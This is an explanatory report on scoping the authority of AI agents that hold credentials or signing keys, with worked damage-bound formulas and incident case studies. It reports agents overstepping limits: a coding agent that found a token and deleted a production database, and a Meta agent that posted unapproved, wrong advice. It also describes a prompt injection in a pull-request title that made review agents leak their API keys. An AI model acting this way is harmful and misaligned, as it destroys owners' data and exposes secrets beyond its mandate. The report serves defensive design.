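# Authorisation scope and blast radius of AI agents with signing authority

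## Signing authority, privileged functions and least privilege

An AI agent is software that chooses and takes actions towards a goal. Today it usually does this by running a language model in a loop and carrying out the steps the model generates. An agent has signing authority when it can produce a signature or credential that another system accepts as approval of an action. Companies and blockchain projects grant this authority so that software can pay suppliers, issue tokens, adjust a lending market or repair a production server without a person carrying out each action. Some agents only read and report, some prepare actions for another party to approve, and some sign and carry out actions themselves.

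Many of these actions are privileged functions, operations that a system lets only named roles perform. Trail of Bits' *Maturing your smart contracts beyond private key risk* gives examples for a lending protocol (a set of blockchain programs that make loans against collateral): listing the assets that people may borrow, setting interest rates and risk parameters, collecting fees, pausing everything in an emergency and upgrading the code. On cloud platforms, privileged functions include deleting a disk and issuing a new credential.

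An agent's authorisation scope is the full set of actions, targets, amounts and times that its credentials permit. Its blast radius is the greatest damage its authority can cause before someone stops it. This depends on the scope, how fast the agent can act and how long people take to withdraw its credentials.

### A key that can mint and a token that can delete

Resolv is a blockchain project that issued USR, a token meant to stay worth one dollar. A user deposited collateral into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds assets and enforces its own rules on who may do what. A service outside the blockchain checked the deposit and then called the function completeSwap, which created ("minted") the new USR. The contract accepted that call only from an address with the role SERVICE_ROLE. The system was conventional automation and used no language model.

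On 22 March 2026 an attacker who had obtained the service's key deposited about $100,000, waited half an hour, and used the key to complete the swap for 50 million USR. A second round about two hours later produced another 30 million. According to CertiK's *Resolv Protocol Incident Analysis*, the contract enforced a minimum USR payout for a swap but no maximum. Halborn's *Explained* adds that the contract did not check the ratio between deposit and mint. USR fell from $1 to $0.03. CertiK puts the loss at about $26.8 million, roughly the value of the attacker's holdings two days later.

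The cloud case did involve a language model. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, kept its database with the hosting provider Railway. In April 2026 its founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the production database. While working on another task, the agent decided to fix a problem by deleting and recreating a storage volume. It searched the company's files for an access token, found one, and used it to send Railway a single delete request. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove custom web domains, as Crane says in a passage quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, and nobody at the company knew that it could also delete volumes.

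Neither receiving system malfunctioned. A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can test whether the number fits the message. If it fits, something that had the key signed exactly this message, but the signature doesn't show why. An access token is cruder, since the server just looks up the string and checks what it permits. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company's interface had always worked that way. A caller authenticates and asks for a change, and the change happens, whether the caller is a person, a deployment script or an agent.

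Accepting a credential as proof of authority is an old and deliberate design. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a capability in its opening glossary as an unforgeable ticket that a system can accept as "incontestable proof" of the presenter's right to an object. Such proof makes automation possible, but it also allowed an attacker to take $292 million from the blockchain project KelpDAO in one transaction on 18 April 2026. This case, too, involved conventional automation. The attacker had compromised the single outside signer that authenticated messages from another blockchain. As Runtime Verification's *Kelp DAO Audit Passed, $292M Left Anyway* points out, the contract that released the money worked as designed.

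A receiving system can check more than the signature. Resolv's contract could have compared the amount minted with the deposit, and Railway could have required a second confirmation. These checks would test the action, not the signer's motives. Adding them effectively narrows the scope of the key.

### Three causes of a wrongful act

An agent's authority can do harm when the agent errs, when someone manipulates it, or when someone steals its key. In the PocketOS case the agent erred, since nobody had told it to delete a database. Abdelwahab describes it as working from an interpretation of its task that drifted.

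Attackers can manipulate an agent through prompt injection, in which they place text in a web page, email or file that the agent reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, collect eleven real attacks on agent systems, including Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and note that the attackers needed little technical skill.

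Key theft caused the Resolv incident, and it is common. Compromised private keys accounted for 43.8% of the cryptocurrency stolen through hacks in 2024, according to figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis, cited by Trail of Bits.

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, and the payment system accepts its signature for at most $5,000 a day and only for payments to twenty approved suppliers. The agent might misread an invoice or follow instructions that a fraudster has hidden in one, or a thief might copy its signing key without accessing the agent. In each case, at most $5,000 a day can leave the account, and only to those suppliers. Without these limits, any of the three events would put the whole account at risk.

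A better model helps with misread and poisoned invoices, but does very little about an intruder who can sign payments without running the model. Even for error and manipulation, it makes failures less frequent without reducing the possible size of the loss. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a guard that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, which still lets an attacker search for the 1% it allows. Trail of Bits makes a similar point about accounts that require several people's signatures. Moving all of a protocol's powers to such an account makes a compromise less likely, but an attacker who gathers enough signatures gets all of those powers.

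Prompt injection and credential theft overlap. An injected instruction can make an agent give away its own credentials, so a model that resists injection prevents some thefts. More importantly, scope limits the damage only where something other than the model enforces it. An instruction telling the agent to pay no more than $5,000 does not stop someone who has stolen its credentials, and the model itself may not follow it.

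### Least privilege

The usual rule for setting scope is least privilege. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credits the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Two years later, Saltzer and Schroeder included it in a paper as one of eight design principles, writing that every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Levchenko (2017) still used that page to teach *CSE 127*, a university course on computer security.

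*Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates least privilege with the card game Solitaire. The game needs to draw in its own window, receive clicks and perhaps save a score to one file. On the common operating systems of the time, it ran with all the user's powers, so a corrupted copy could read the user's email and sell what it found. If the game had only the powers it needs, a corrupted copy could at worst spoil the game.

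Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for least privilege is that it limits the damage from an accident or error. They add that when someone misuses a privilege, auditors have fewer programs to examine because fewer could have been responsible.

Saltzer and Schroeder also explain why excess privilege tends to persist. When a program lacks a permission it needs, it breaks and somebody soon fixes it, but normal use never exposes a permission it doesn't need. Their remedy is to start from no access and grant every permission explicitly. The PocketOS token had excess privilege that managing domains would never have exposed. Railway offered narrower tokens, tied to one workspace or one project, but Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create a token produced the widest kind.

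### The confused deputy

Least privilege does not cover everything, and the standard demonstration is an incident from the 1970s. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in the directory SYSX, so the operators gave it a licence to write files in that directory. The company's billing records were in SYSX too. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

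The compiler used its own right to access the billing file on behalf of a customer who had no such right. According to Hardy, the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for each request.

Limiting the compiler's licence to the statistics file would have saved the bills, but a customer could still have named the statistics file as the output and ruined it, because the compiler needed to write to it. Even the narrowest permission a program needs can therefore be used on behalf of the wrong person. Hardy's solution was to make the customer hand over the right to the output file along with its name. The compiler would then use the customer's right for the customer's file and its own right for the statistics file.

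A language-model agent is this kind of deputy whenever it reads text from strangers while holding its owner's credentials. If a stranger's comment on a software project leads the agent to publish a private file, the server accepts the request because it carries the owner's credential. The agent is in one respect worse off than the compiler, because it receives its owner's request and the stranger's comment as one stretch of text, whereas the compiler received the customer's file name in a known place.

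### Permissions held and effects brought about

Any audit of an agent needs Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority. A permission is a right to act on something directly. Authority covers all the effects a program can cause, whether through its own permissions or through permitted dealings with other programs. Suppose Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice is willing to send Bob copies, Bob has authority to read the file, although the list of permissions does not show it. Miller and Shapiro note that nobody can tell whether Saltzer and Schroeder meant least permission or least authority by "least privilege", and that the difference is enormous.

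Rekt's *Resolv Labs* (2026), drawing on the project's own post-mortem, traces the intrusion at Resolv to an outside project where a contractor had once worked. A compromised credential for the code-hosting site GitHub let the attacker run a malicious build workflow, which copied out further credentials. After exploring Resolv's cloud systems for some days, the attacker reached the minting key, though no list of the GitHub credential's permissions would have included minting USR.

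To bound authority, Miller and Shapiro start from a map of permissions, with an arrow from each program to everything it may access or send messages to. The agent may be able to affect anything that a chain of arrows leads to, but it cannot affect anything else. Knowing how the programs along the chain behave can tighten this bound. For example, if the agent can reach the treasury only through a payment service whose code never pays more than $100 at a time, that limit applies to the agent too. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues later proposed formal definitions of these bounds in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016). Relying on an intermediary's behaviour works when it runs fixed code that somebody has checked. It fails when the intermediary is another language-model agent, because no one can prove what that agent will refuse to pass on. A cautious auditor then has to assume that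 the first agent can affect anything it can reach through the second.

### Granting permissions before the task is known

Least privilege assumes that someone knows what the job requires. This is roughly true for a phone app, because the developer builds it for a fixed set of tasks and declares the permissions it requests, and an analyst can read the code to see whether it needs them.

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that an agent has no such code to read, because the model works out its steps as it goes. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, saying that the work is done. The right policy lets the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, and nothing else. Nobody could have written that policy before the request arrived. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer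 needs to write anything, so its permissions should change, but it has now read comments from strangers that might influence any decision about what it needs next. Wiping its memory would be safe but would lose useful work.

The system cannot simply forbid departures from the original request. An agent summarising issue 745 may find that it depends on another issue and sensibly summarise both. Inside the model, following that link and obeying a planted instruction are the same kind of event. They differ in the source and scope of the new instruction, and current agents track the source poorly.

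Least privilege was hard to determine even before language models. In *The Structure of Authority*, Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro (2005) compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command cp receives two file names, and since it might receive any names, it needs the power to open every file the user can. With cat, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them to the command, so cat needs access only to those two. Even for a program of a few hundred lines, then, the least privilege depended on how the request arrived. An agent that can plan its own work and use dozens of tools is much more like cp.

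How serious this is depends on the job. A general assistant's future actions are open-ended, but a service that mints tokens against deposits does only one thing, so its owner can set tight limits in advance whether or not a language model runs it. Resolv's service had this narrow job, but its permission was unlimited.

### Reversible and final actions

Two permissions of equal size can differ greatly in danger if only one of the actions they allow can be undone. The survey *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes actions through ordinary web interfaces as reversible and their credentials as limited in scope. It describes blockchain transactions as final and the private key as a bearer asset, meaning that whoever has the key has control.

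This is a fair rule of thumb, but the two cases above don't fit it neatly. PocketOS's token gave the maximum access available. Railway's API deleted volumes immediately, with no undo, while its dashboard allowed 48 hours to reverse the same action. After the incident, Railway extended the 48 hours to the API. So whether a deletion was final depended on which interface the request came through, and Railway could change that in a week.

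Blockchain actions can be final to different degrees. Two days after the Resolv attack, the thief's addresses held about 32 million tokens of a wrapped form of USR, worth about $2 million, and ether worth nearly $25 million. An issuer can sometimes freeze or destroy its own tokens if it has kept a privileged function that allows this, but it cannot do the same to ether.

Undoing an action also takes time and work. Railway recovered the PocketOS data, but the deletion had made the backups appear to be gone too. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes PocketOS rebuilding what it could by hand in the meantime, while customers depended on it for their reservations. A 48-hour window for restoring data helps only if someone notices the deletion in time and the credential that can delete the data cannot also delete the means of restoring it.

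Read access can also have irreversible consequences. An agent that cannot change anything may still send a customer list or a private key to an outsider. The owner can replace the key but cannot undo the disclosure of the list.

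## Calculating the worst that an agent's authority allows

An auditor can work out an agent's blast radius before anything goes wrong, because the calculation doesn't depend on guessing what the agent will do. It starts from the credentials:

1. List every function the credentials can call, including those the agent has never used.
2. For each function, find the most harmful argument that the receiving system would accept, such as the largest amount or the worst recipient.
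3. Multiply the harm from that call by the number of times the agent could make it before someone withdraws its authority.

No function can lose more than there is to lose through it. So for each one:

damage = the smaller of (harm per call × calls before revocation) and (everything the function can reach)

Adding up these figures overstates the total when several functions draw on the same account, since the agent can empty it only once. It understates the total, which is much more dangerous, when one function can change the limits on another. OpenZeppelin's *Lombard LBTC Rate Limits Audit* (2026) describes an example in the contracts for a token backed by bitcoin. MINTER_ROLE can mint up to a set amount per period, and MANAGER_ROLE can raise that amount, with no waiting period, until there is effectively no cap. The minting limit therefore does not constrain a credential with both roles.

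The number of calls depends on the revocation time, which runs from the first wrongful action until the agent no longer has any authority. It includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and reaching someone who can do it. If the agent can issue itself a second credential, cancelling the original one doesn't end this period.

### An agent that pays invoices

A hypothetical company has $40 million in its treasury and an agent that pays its invoices. The payment system accepts the agent's signature on a payment of any size to any account. At 8 pm on a Saturday, the agent starts paying false invoices. Someone in the finance team notices at 7 am on Monday and needs an hour to find an administrator who can cancel the key, so the revocation time is 36 hours. The most harmful permitted call is a single payment of $40 million, so the bound is $40 million. It would be the same if the company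 could cancel the key within a minute.

A limit of $10,000 per payment does almost nothing on its own to reduce the worst-case loss. The agent could still empty the treasury in 36 hours by making 4,000 payments, one every 32 seconds, which software can easily do.

A limit on the total over time helps. Suppose the payment system also refuses any payment that would bring the agent's total for the past 24 hours above $50,000. The agent can spend $50,000 at once, in five payments, but must then wait 24 hours before it can spend another $50,000. A third round would have to wait until hour 48, and by then the key no longer works. The bound is therefore $100,000, or 0.25% of the treasury.

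In general, let L be the limit, W the length of the window it applies to and T the revocation time. The agent gets one full allowance at the start and another each time a whole window has passed:

D = L × (⌊T/W⌋ + 1), or the whole treasury if that is smaller

Here ⌊T/W⌋ is T divided by W, rounded down. The $10,000 limit doesn't appear in the formula because it only forces the agent to split the money into more payments, which might make the fraud easier to notice.

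The bound moves in steps as the revocation time changes. Cutting the revocation time from 36 hours to 12 halves the bound to $50,000. Cutting it from 12 hours to one minute doesn't lower the bound further, because the agent can spend its first allowance in seconds. A company that can revoke authority quickly should therefore shorten the window too. A limit of $12,500 in any six hours permits the same average spending, but with a revocation time of one hour it lowers the bound to $12,500. However, the agent then can't pay two $10,000 invoices in one morning.

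At the other extreme, a fraud that nobody notices for a year could cost $18.3 million even under the $50,000 limit. The limit gives the company time to react, but that only helps if someone is checking the payments.

The formula also depends on how the payment system counts spending. Lombard's contracts use a "leaky bucket", which tracks an outstanding amount that drains continuously. A minter that has spent its full allowance can immediately resume minting at the rate the bucket drains. OpenZeppelin found that a minter could reach twice the limit within a window, although the code's comments described the limit as the maximum. Lombard corrected the comments. For a leaky bucket the bound is L × (1 + T/W), which gives the invoice agent $125,000 over 36 hours. A counter that resets at midnight is even looser, because the agent can spend one allowance just before midnight and another just after.

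| Revocation time | Any rolling 24 hours | Leaky bucket | Reset at midnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $50,000 | $52,000 | $100,000 |
| 12 hours | $50,000 | $75,000 | $100,000 |
| 36 hours | $100,000 | $125,000 | $150,000 |
| 60 hours | $150,000 | $175,000 | $200,000 |
| 90 hours | $200,000 | $237,500 | $250,000 |

All of these figures are for one agent with one key. If several agents can pay from the same treasury, the company has to add their allowances together.

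### What a cap on money leaves out

The $100,000 bound covers only money that leaves the treasury through the agent's own payments. If false invoices use up the allowance, honest suppliers go unpaid and may stop deliveries. A payment to a company under sanctions can bring a fine many times larger than the payment. If the agent can also edit supplier records, it can replace a supplier's bank details, and the next large payment a person approves will go to the wrong account without using any of the agent's allowance.

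Some of the most harmful functions don't take an amount. At the lending protocol Aave, an automated change to a price setting moved no money itself but led to forced sales of borrowers' collateral.

The calculation therefore needs separate totals for assets moved directly and for losses caused to others. An auditor can usually set a firm ceiling on the direct total. Losses to others depend on who relies on the system and how they respond, so the auditor may have to record an estimate with its assumptions, or state that no bound is known.

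### The Resolv theft of 22 March 2026

The minting key in the Resolv theft belonged to conventional automation and had no such ceiling. Live Bitcoin News' *Inside Resolv’s $25M Crypto Breach and the 80M USR Mint Attack* and Index.vn's *How Resolv Lost $25 Million* (2026) both summarise the post-mortem Resolv published in April. The attackers entered Resolv's cloud systems with stolen credentials and tried several times to gain the right to sign with the minting key, but the access controls blocked them. They then found a more privileged role that could edit the key's access policy, and used it to give themselves that right. An audit of this role should therefore have included everything the minting key could do.

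The attacker first minted 50 million USR illicitly at 02:21 UTC on a Sunday. Within 17 minutes USR was trading at $0.025 on its most liquid exchange pool, according to The Block's *Resolv's USR stablecoin depegs after attacker mints 80 million unbacked tokens* (2026). Resolv's monitoring flagged the transaction within about an hour. The second mint, of 30 million, followed at 03:41, 80 minutes after the first. CertiK gives a gap of about two hours, which fits better if counted from the attacker's first deposit at 01:51. According to Resolv's logs, the attackers were still active at 05:15. Resolv paused its contracts at 05:16 and revoked the stolen cloud credentials at 05:30, so the revocation time, counted from the first mint, was a little over three hours.

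Published accounts of the attacker's deposits range from $100,000 to $300,000. The $300,000 figure counts three swap requests of $100,000 each, as in QuillAudits' *Resolv Labs $25M Exploit* (2026). But c4lvin's *Reflections on the Resolv Protocol Exploit* (2026) and OAK Research's *The Resolv (USR) Hack* (2026) both report that the middle request belonged to an ordinary user, who received the usual 100,000 or so USR. Removing that request leaves $200,000, which matches the two illicit mints in the post-mortem. Both reports still give the attacker's total as $300,000, which is inconsistent with their own account of the middle request. The $100,000 figure covers only the deposit behind the first mint.

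### Why 80 million tokens brought in $25 million

The new USR was worth only what someone would give for it. One way to turn it into money was to redeem it with Resolv, but this was slow and restricted. Resolv's developer documentation, *USR*, allows up to 24 hours for redemption. Yearn's *Resolv wstUSR* (2026), a risk report on the wrapped form of the token, adds that only approved wallets could redeem. According to Rekt, Resolv had processed $0.5 million of redemptions before the pause, and the collateral of about $141 million stayed in place.

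The attacker sold on exchanges instead. On a typical blockchain exchange, a seller trades with a pool that holds two tokens, and a formula lowers a token's price as more of it is sold to the pool. The simplest formula keeps the product of the two balances constant. Under that formula, if a pool holds 10 million USR and $10 million, selling it 10 million USR brings in $5 million. Selling it 80 million brings in only $8.9 million and leaves the price near one cent. However many tokens a seller has, the pool can't pay out more dollars than it holds. The exchange Curve, where USR fell furthest, uses a flatter formula for pairs of dollar tokens, but the same limit applies.

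Yearn reports that the attacker sold tokens on several exchanges for $0.50 to $0.88 each. Resolv later destroyed or blacklisted about 46 million of the 80 million tokens. If the attacker made the $25 million by selling the other 34 million, the average price was a little over $0.70.

The key's blast radius was larger than $25 million, a figure that reflects how much money was in the pools that night and how quickly the price fell. The contract set no upper limit on the amount it would accept, so the worst case included all the money that anyone would pay for USR at close to a dollar. It might also have included the collateral, because Resolv's backend completed redemptions as well as mints, and Rekt reports that the same key controlled further contracts, including one that managed requests. An auditor would have had to check whether the key could approve a redemption.

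The loss also spread to lenders because several lending markets valued USR at a fixed $1, whatever its price on exchanges. Traders could buy it cheaply, deposit it as collateral, borrow against the full dollar and never repay. In one market on the lending protocol Morpho, borrowers owed about $4,900 against USR before the theft. Afterwards, about $6.2 million flowed in from investment pools, 96% of it from pools managed by the firm Gauntlet. c4lvin blames a tool that automatically moved idle money to markets where borrowers wanted it. OAK Research at first agreed, then attributed the inflow to an attack that forced deposits onto the pools.

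Another lender, Fluid, faced more than $11 million in potential bad debt, and Sentora's *Market Incident Report* puts the potential total across lenders at over $100 million. Much of this potential bad debt never became a loss, because Resolv redeemed at full value the tokens issued before the theft and borrowers repaid their debts. Inverse Finance, which paused its market within 15 minutes, ended with about $340,000 of bad debt on $10 million of loans. An auditor who counted only what Resolv's key could mint or transfer would have missed all of these losses.

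### What a ratio check or a supply cap would have changed

If the contract had refused to mint USR worth more than 101% of the deposit, two deposits of $100,000 would have produced at most 202,000 USR, a gain of $2,000. This check would have stopped the attack as it happened, but it limits only the return on each deposit. An attacker with $10 million could still gain $100,000 per call and repeat the call until someone noticed, so the contract also needs a limit on the total USR minted.

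A cap on the total supply might not have prevented the theft, depending on when Resolv set it. Yearn counted 350.7 million USR in circulation on 9 February 2026. By the day before the theft, the supply had fallen to about 102 million. A cap set just above the February supply would have left room for nearly 250 million new tokens, three times what the attacker minted.

A cap on the rate of minting works better. With a cap of 1% of supply in any 24 hours, the attacker could have minted about a million USR during the three hours, and no more than that even if Resolv had taken most of the day to respond. The cap would also delay honest customers, since someone depositing $5 million would have to wait several days for all their tokens. Resolv has said it will add both minting caps and price checks to its contracts.

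QuillAudits, which sells monitoring, estimates that an automatic pause after the first mint would have cut the loss to about $8 million, but it doesn't show how it reached this number. The first mint created 50 million USR and the price collapsed within 17 minutes, so the pause would have had to come very quickly. Without a cap on a single call, even a short revocation time doesn't firmly limit the loss.

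### Why stopping took more signatures than minting

One key was enough to mint USR because minting was routine. Customers expected their tokens within about a minute at any hour, so a machine had to sign. Pausing required a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of its key holders have signed. Yearn lists the threshold as three of five, but OAK Research says four of four, and c4lvin also says four.

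According to Yearn, the same multisig could also grant roles and change parameters with no waiting period, which may be why Resolv protected it this way. Requiring several signatures makes sense for those powers, since anyone who controlled the account could give themselves the right to mint. Pausing required the same signatures, although a wrongful pause does far less damage than a wrongful mint.

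c4lvin found that collecting the signatures took about an hour after someone had submitted the pause transaction. The rest of the three hours went on noticing the theft, tracing how the attackers had got in and shutting down backend services. The second mint probably happened before anyone had submitted the pause at all, so a lower signature threshold alone would not have prevented it.

The analysts YieldsAndMore, quoted by c4lvin, propose that one signature should be enough to trigger an emergency pause, and that as many team members as possible should be able to sign. The damage formula supports this if the pause key can do nothing else. Such a key can't create tokens, so the worst it can cause is an outage that lasts until the multisig lifts the pause. That outage can still hurt customers who need to withdraw or repay a loan.

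### Risk scores and expected loss

Many organisations would rate an agent more simply, by scoring its scope and the severity of a failure from one to five and multiplying the scores. Without limits, the invoice agent might get two for scope, because it has only one function, and five for severity, making ten. With the limits, severity might fall to three, making six. The limits reduce the bound by a factor of 400, from $40 million to $100,000, but reduce the score by less than half. An agent that reads harmless files on forty systems might get five for scope and two for severity, which also makes ten. The scores also leave out time, so revocation times of an hour and a month give the same score.

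Scores can still help a company with hundreds of agents decide which to examine first. A general rating can also give a correct warning, but assessors can disagree. The rating firm Credora had given USR a junk rating before the theft, DL News reports. Five days before the theft, the risk manager Steakhouse Financial had praised Resolv's "institutional rigor", according to OAK Research. Neither assessment specified how many tokens Resolv's key should be able to mint.

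Expected loss, the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, is a more serious alternative. Suppose the invoice agent has a 2% chance each year of a failure that reaches its bound. The expected loss is $800,000 a year without limits and $2,000 with them. If the limits cost $30,000 a year in late fees and staff time, they are clearly worth having. Paying someone to watch the account at weekends could halve the remaining bound, but it would save only $1,000 a year in expected loss. The worst case alone can't show whether such measures are worth their cost, because it doesn't account for how likely a failure is.

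The 2% figure is the weak point. CertiK dates the grant of Resolv's minting role to December 2024, about fifteen months before the theft, though Rekt says May 2024. Fifteen months without a theft is weak evidence of safety, because even if the chance of theft were 18% a month, about one key in twenty would survive that long. The Chainalysis data that Trail of Bits cite show that compromised keys accounted for five times as much stolen money in 2024 as any other verified type of attack. That is a good reason to include key theft in every worst case, but the data don't give the probability that a particular key will leak. Attackers also choose their targets, so a key that can be used to take more money is likely to attract more attempts.

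Calculating the bound doesn't require such a probability, so the bound is the better test for whether to grant the authority at all. A 2% annual chance of losing the company's whole $40 million treasury has the same expected loss as a steady cost of $800,000 a year, but the company can budget for the steady cost and may not survive losing the treasury. Once the bound is a sum the company could survive losing, it can use expected loss to decide how much more to spend on reducing the bound.

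## Choosing between read-only, proposal-only and execution

Limits on amount and time reduce the damage an agent's signature can do, and an owner can reduce it further by restricting whether the agent can sign and whether its signature is enough on its own. A read-only agent can observe and report but cannot sign or change anything. A proposal-only agent prepares actions that take effect only if another party approves them. An execution-capable agent's signature is enough for an action to take effect.

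| | Read-only | Proposal-only | Execution-capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | Credentials that can read data | Read credentials and a right to submit drafts, or a share of a key that cannot sign alone | A key or token that the receiving system accepts by itself |
| Worst case if the agent errs | Someone acts on a wrong report, or the report contains private data | A reviewer approves a bad action | Everything the scope permits before revocation |
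| Worst case if someone manipulates it | The attacker obtains whatever the agent can read, or steers the people who trust it | A harmful action looks routine and gets approval | The same bound, which the attacker reaches on purpose |
| Worst case if someone steals its key | The thief copies all the data, including any other credentials in it | The thief submits false proposals and reads what the agent could read | The thief signs up to the limits without running the agent |
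| Delay | A person still has to act on the report | Minutes to days | Seconds |
| Human work | Carrying out every action | Checking every action | Setting limits, watching for trouble and revoking |
| Suitable tasks | Monitoring, analysis, audits | Rare, large or irreversible actions | Frequent small actions and urgent ones |

Whether an agent is read-only, proposal-only or execution-capable depends on what the receiving system accepts. An agent that can find a token the server accepts without confirmation is execution-capable, even if the coding tool it runs in asks the user to confirm each command. PocketOS's agent used such a token to delete the database.

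On a blockchain, threshold signing can enforce a proposal-only design. Several parties each hold a share of a key, and a set number of them must cooperate to produce a signature. Algithami describes an arrangement in which the agent has one share and the user's phone or hardware wallet has another, so an intruder on the agent's computer gets a share that can't produce a signature alone. An automatic checking service can also hold a share, but its checks are binding only if every signature requires that share. In that case, all signing stops when the service goes offline, and an attacker who can't steal the money may still be able to block payments.

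### The five patterns in Algithami's survey

Algithami's survey draws on 317 studies, systems and standards, and sorts the ways of connecting an agent to a blockchain into five patterns. In Pattern I, read-only analytics, the agent queries blockchain data and answers questions such as whether a lending protocol is safe.

Pattern II, simulation and intent generation, is proposal-only. A user might ask for a low-risk return on 10,000 USDC (tokens worth one dollar each). The agent lists places to deposit the money, obtains quotes and simulates each plan on a copy of the blockchain. It scores the results and shows the best few to the user, who decides whether to sign. The simulation can reveal side effects that aren't visible in the raw transaction, such as a standing permission for another contract to withdraw the user's tokens. Algithami warns that users may not understand the preview, and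 that approving every transaction becomes a bottleneck when there are many small ones.

Patterns III and IV both allow execution. In Pattern III, delegated execution, code on the blockchain accepts the agent's signature only for stated actions, amounts and times. Algithami recommends it for predictable, recurring work such as regular payments. Pattern IV, autonomous signing, suits trading and treasury management that can't wait for a person. A separate signing service or protected hardware holds the key, and a policy engine, usually outside the blockchain, checks each request.

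Pattern III is easier for an auditor to bound because the limits are in the account itself. The bound in Pattern IV holds only while the policy engine and the signing service work, and an intruder may compromise them together with the agent if they share credentials. Algithami calls such correlated failure the most dangerous kind. The survey is also inconsistent about how tightly Pattern IV constrains the agent. Its detailed description includes spending limits, lists of permitted addresses and simulation before signing, while its later comparison refers to "minimal transaction-level constraints." These versions could have very different blast radii, so an auditor can't determine the worst case just from knowing that a system follows Pattern IV.

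In Pattern V, multi-agent workflows, one agent proposes an action, others check it and vote, and a simple executor carries out whatever passes. The survey's summary places this pattern last in an order of increasing authority and risk. That ranking seems wrong insofar as no agent in Pattern V can act alone, while the agent in Pattern IV can. Pattern V is closer to a proposal-only design with software as the approver. Algithami worries mainly that the agents could collude, but even without collusion, a checker built on the same model as the proposer may accept the proposer's mistakes.

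### Harm from an agent that only reads

Read-only agents cannot sign transactions, and Algithami's comparison credits them with "maximum safety" for that reason. But a read-only agent still has to send its report somewhere, and that report may contain anything the agent can read.

Security researcher Aonan Guan demonstrated this in April 2026 with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. They targeted Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that examines proposed changes to software on GitHub. According to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, Guan typed an instruction into the title of a proposed change, and the agent posted its own API key as a comment. Anyone holding such a key can typically use the provider's models at the owner's expense. The same injection worked on coding agents from Google and GitHub.

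SecurityWeek reports that the attack could make the review agent run commands, extract credentials and present them as a security finding. An agent that can run commands is not strictly read-only. But an agent that could only read files and post comments could leak a key in the same way if one of those files contained the key and strangers could see the comments.

Leaks can also happen without an attacker. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the variables on the computer instead and leaked live passwords.

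In August 2025, thieves used stolen access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams, to copy data from its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores companies' sales records. CyberScoop reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The thieves automated the copying with a script and searched the data for further credentials, including keys to Amazon's cloud. Drift's tokens may have permitted more than reading, but reading was enough for this theft. Anyone who can read data containing a working credential can also do whatever that credential permits.

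A read-only agent can therefore have a larger blast radius than one that pays bills. Suppose an agent can read 500,000 customer records, and each leaked record costs the company $4 in notices, claims and lost business. The worst case is $2 million, twenty times the $100,000 worst case for the invoice agent with a daily limit. Revoking access quickly helps less here than with payments, because a program can copy the records in minutes.

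An agent can also do harm by misleading the people who read its reports. In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*. The advice was wrong, according to NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data*, and an employee who followed it exposed company and user data to unauthorised staff. The exposure lasted nearly two hours, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data. The agent could post messages, so it too had slightly more than read access, but the employee made the harmful change. The result would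 probably have been the same if the engineer had pasted the advice into the forum.

Attackers can cause such mistakes by corrupting the data the agent reads. Algithami calls this "decision manipulation" and recommends consulting several independent sources and reporting any conflict between them. Suppose one data provider reports a loan's collateral as 150% of the debt and another reports 90%. An agent that averages them would report 120%, which looks safe. It would be more useful to report that the two disagree, because one of them may be wrong or compromised.

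The most reliable way to prevent leaks is to keep secrets out of the agent's reach, since an agent can't reveal a password it never sees. If the agent needs private data, its owner can restrict who receives the output. A security-review agent that sends its findings to a private channel is safer than one that posts public comments, although the people in that channel can still act on a false finding.

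### What review saves on each action

The owner has to choose between proposal-only and execution for actions that change something. Algithami advises that applications managing "significant value" should generally start with Pattern II or III. Algithami gives no figure for significant value, but the owner can work one out with a simple calculation.

Let p be the chance that an action is bad, r the share of bad actions that reviewers catch, L the loss from a bad action and c the cost of a review. On average, review is worth its cost when

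p × r × L > c

Suppose one of the invoice agent's payments in every 1,000 is bad, reviewers catch 90% of the bad ones, and each review costs $20 in staff time. If a bad payment costs $100,000, review saves an average of $90 per payment, well above its cost. If the payment system caps the loss at $10,000, review saves an average of only $9, which is less than its cost. Review breaks even when a bad payment costs about $22,200.

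| Average cost per payment | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| A bad payment costs $100,000 | $100 | $10 in losses + $20 = $30 |
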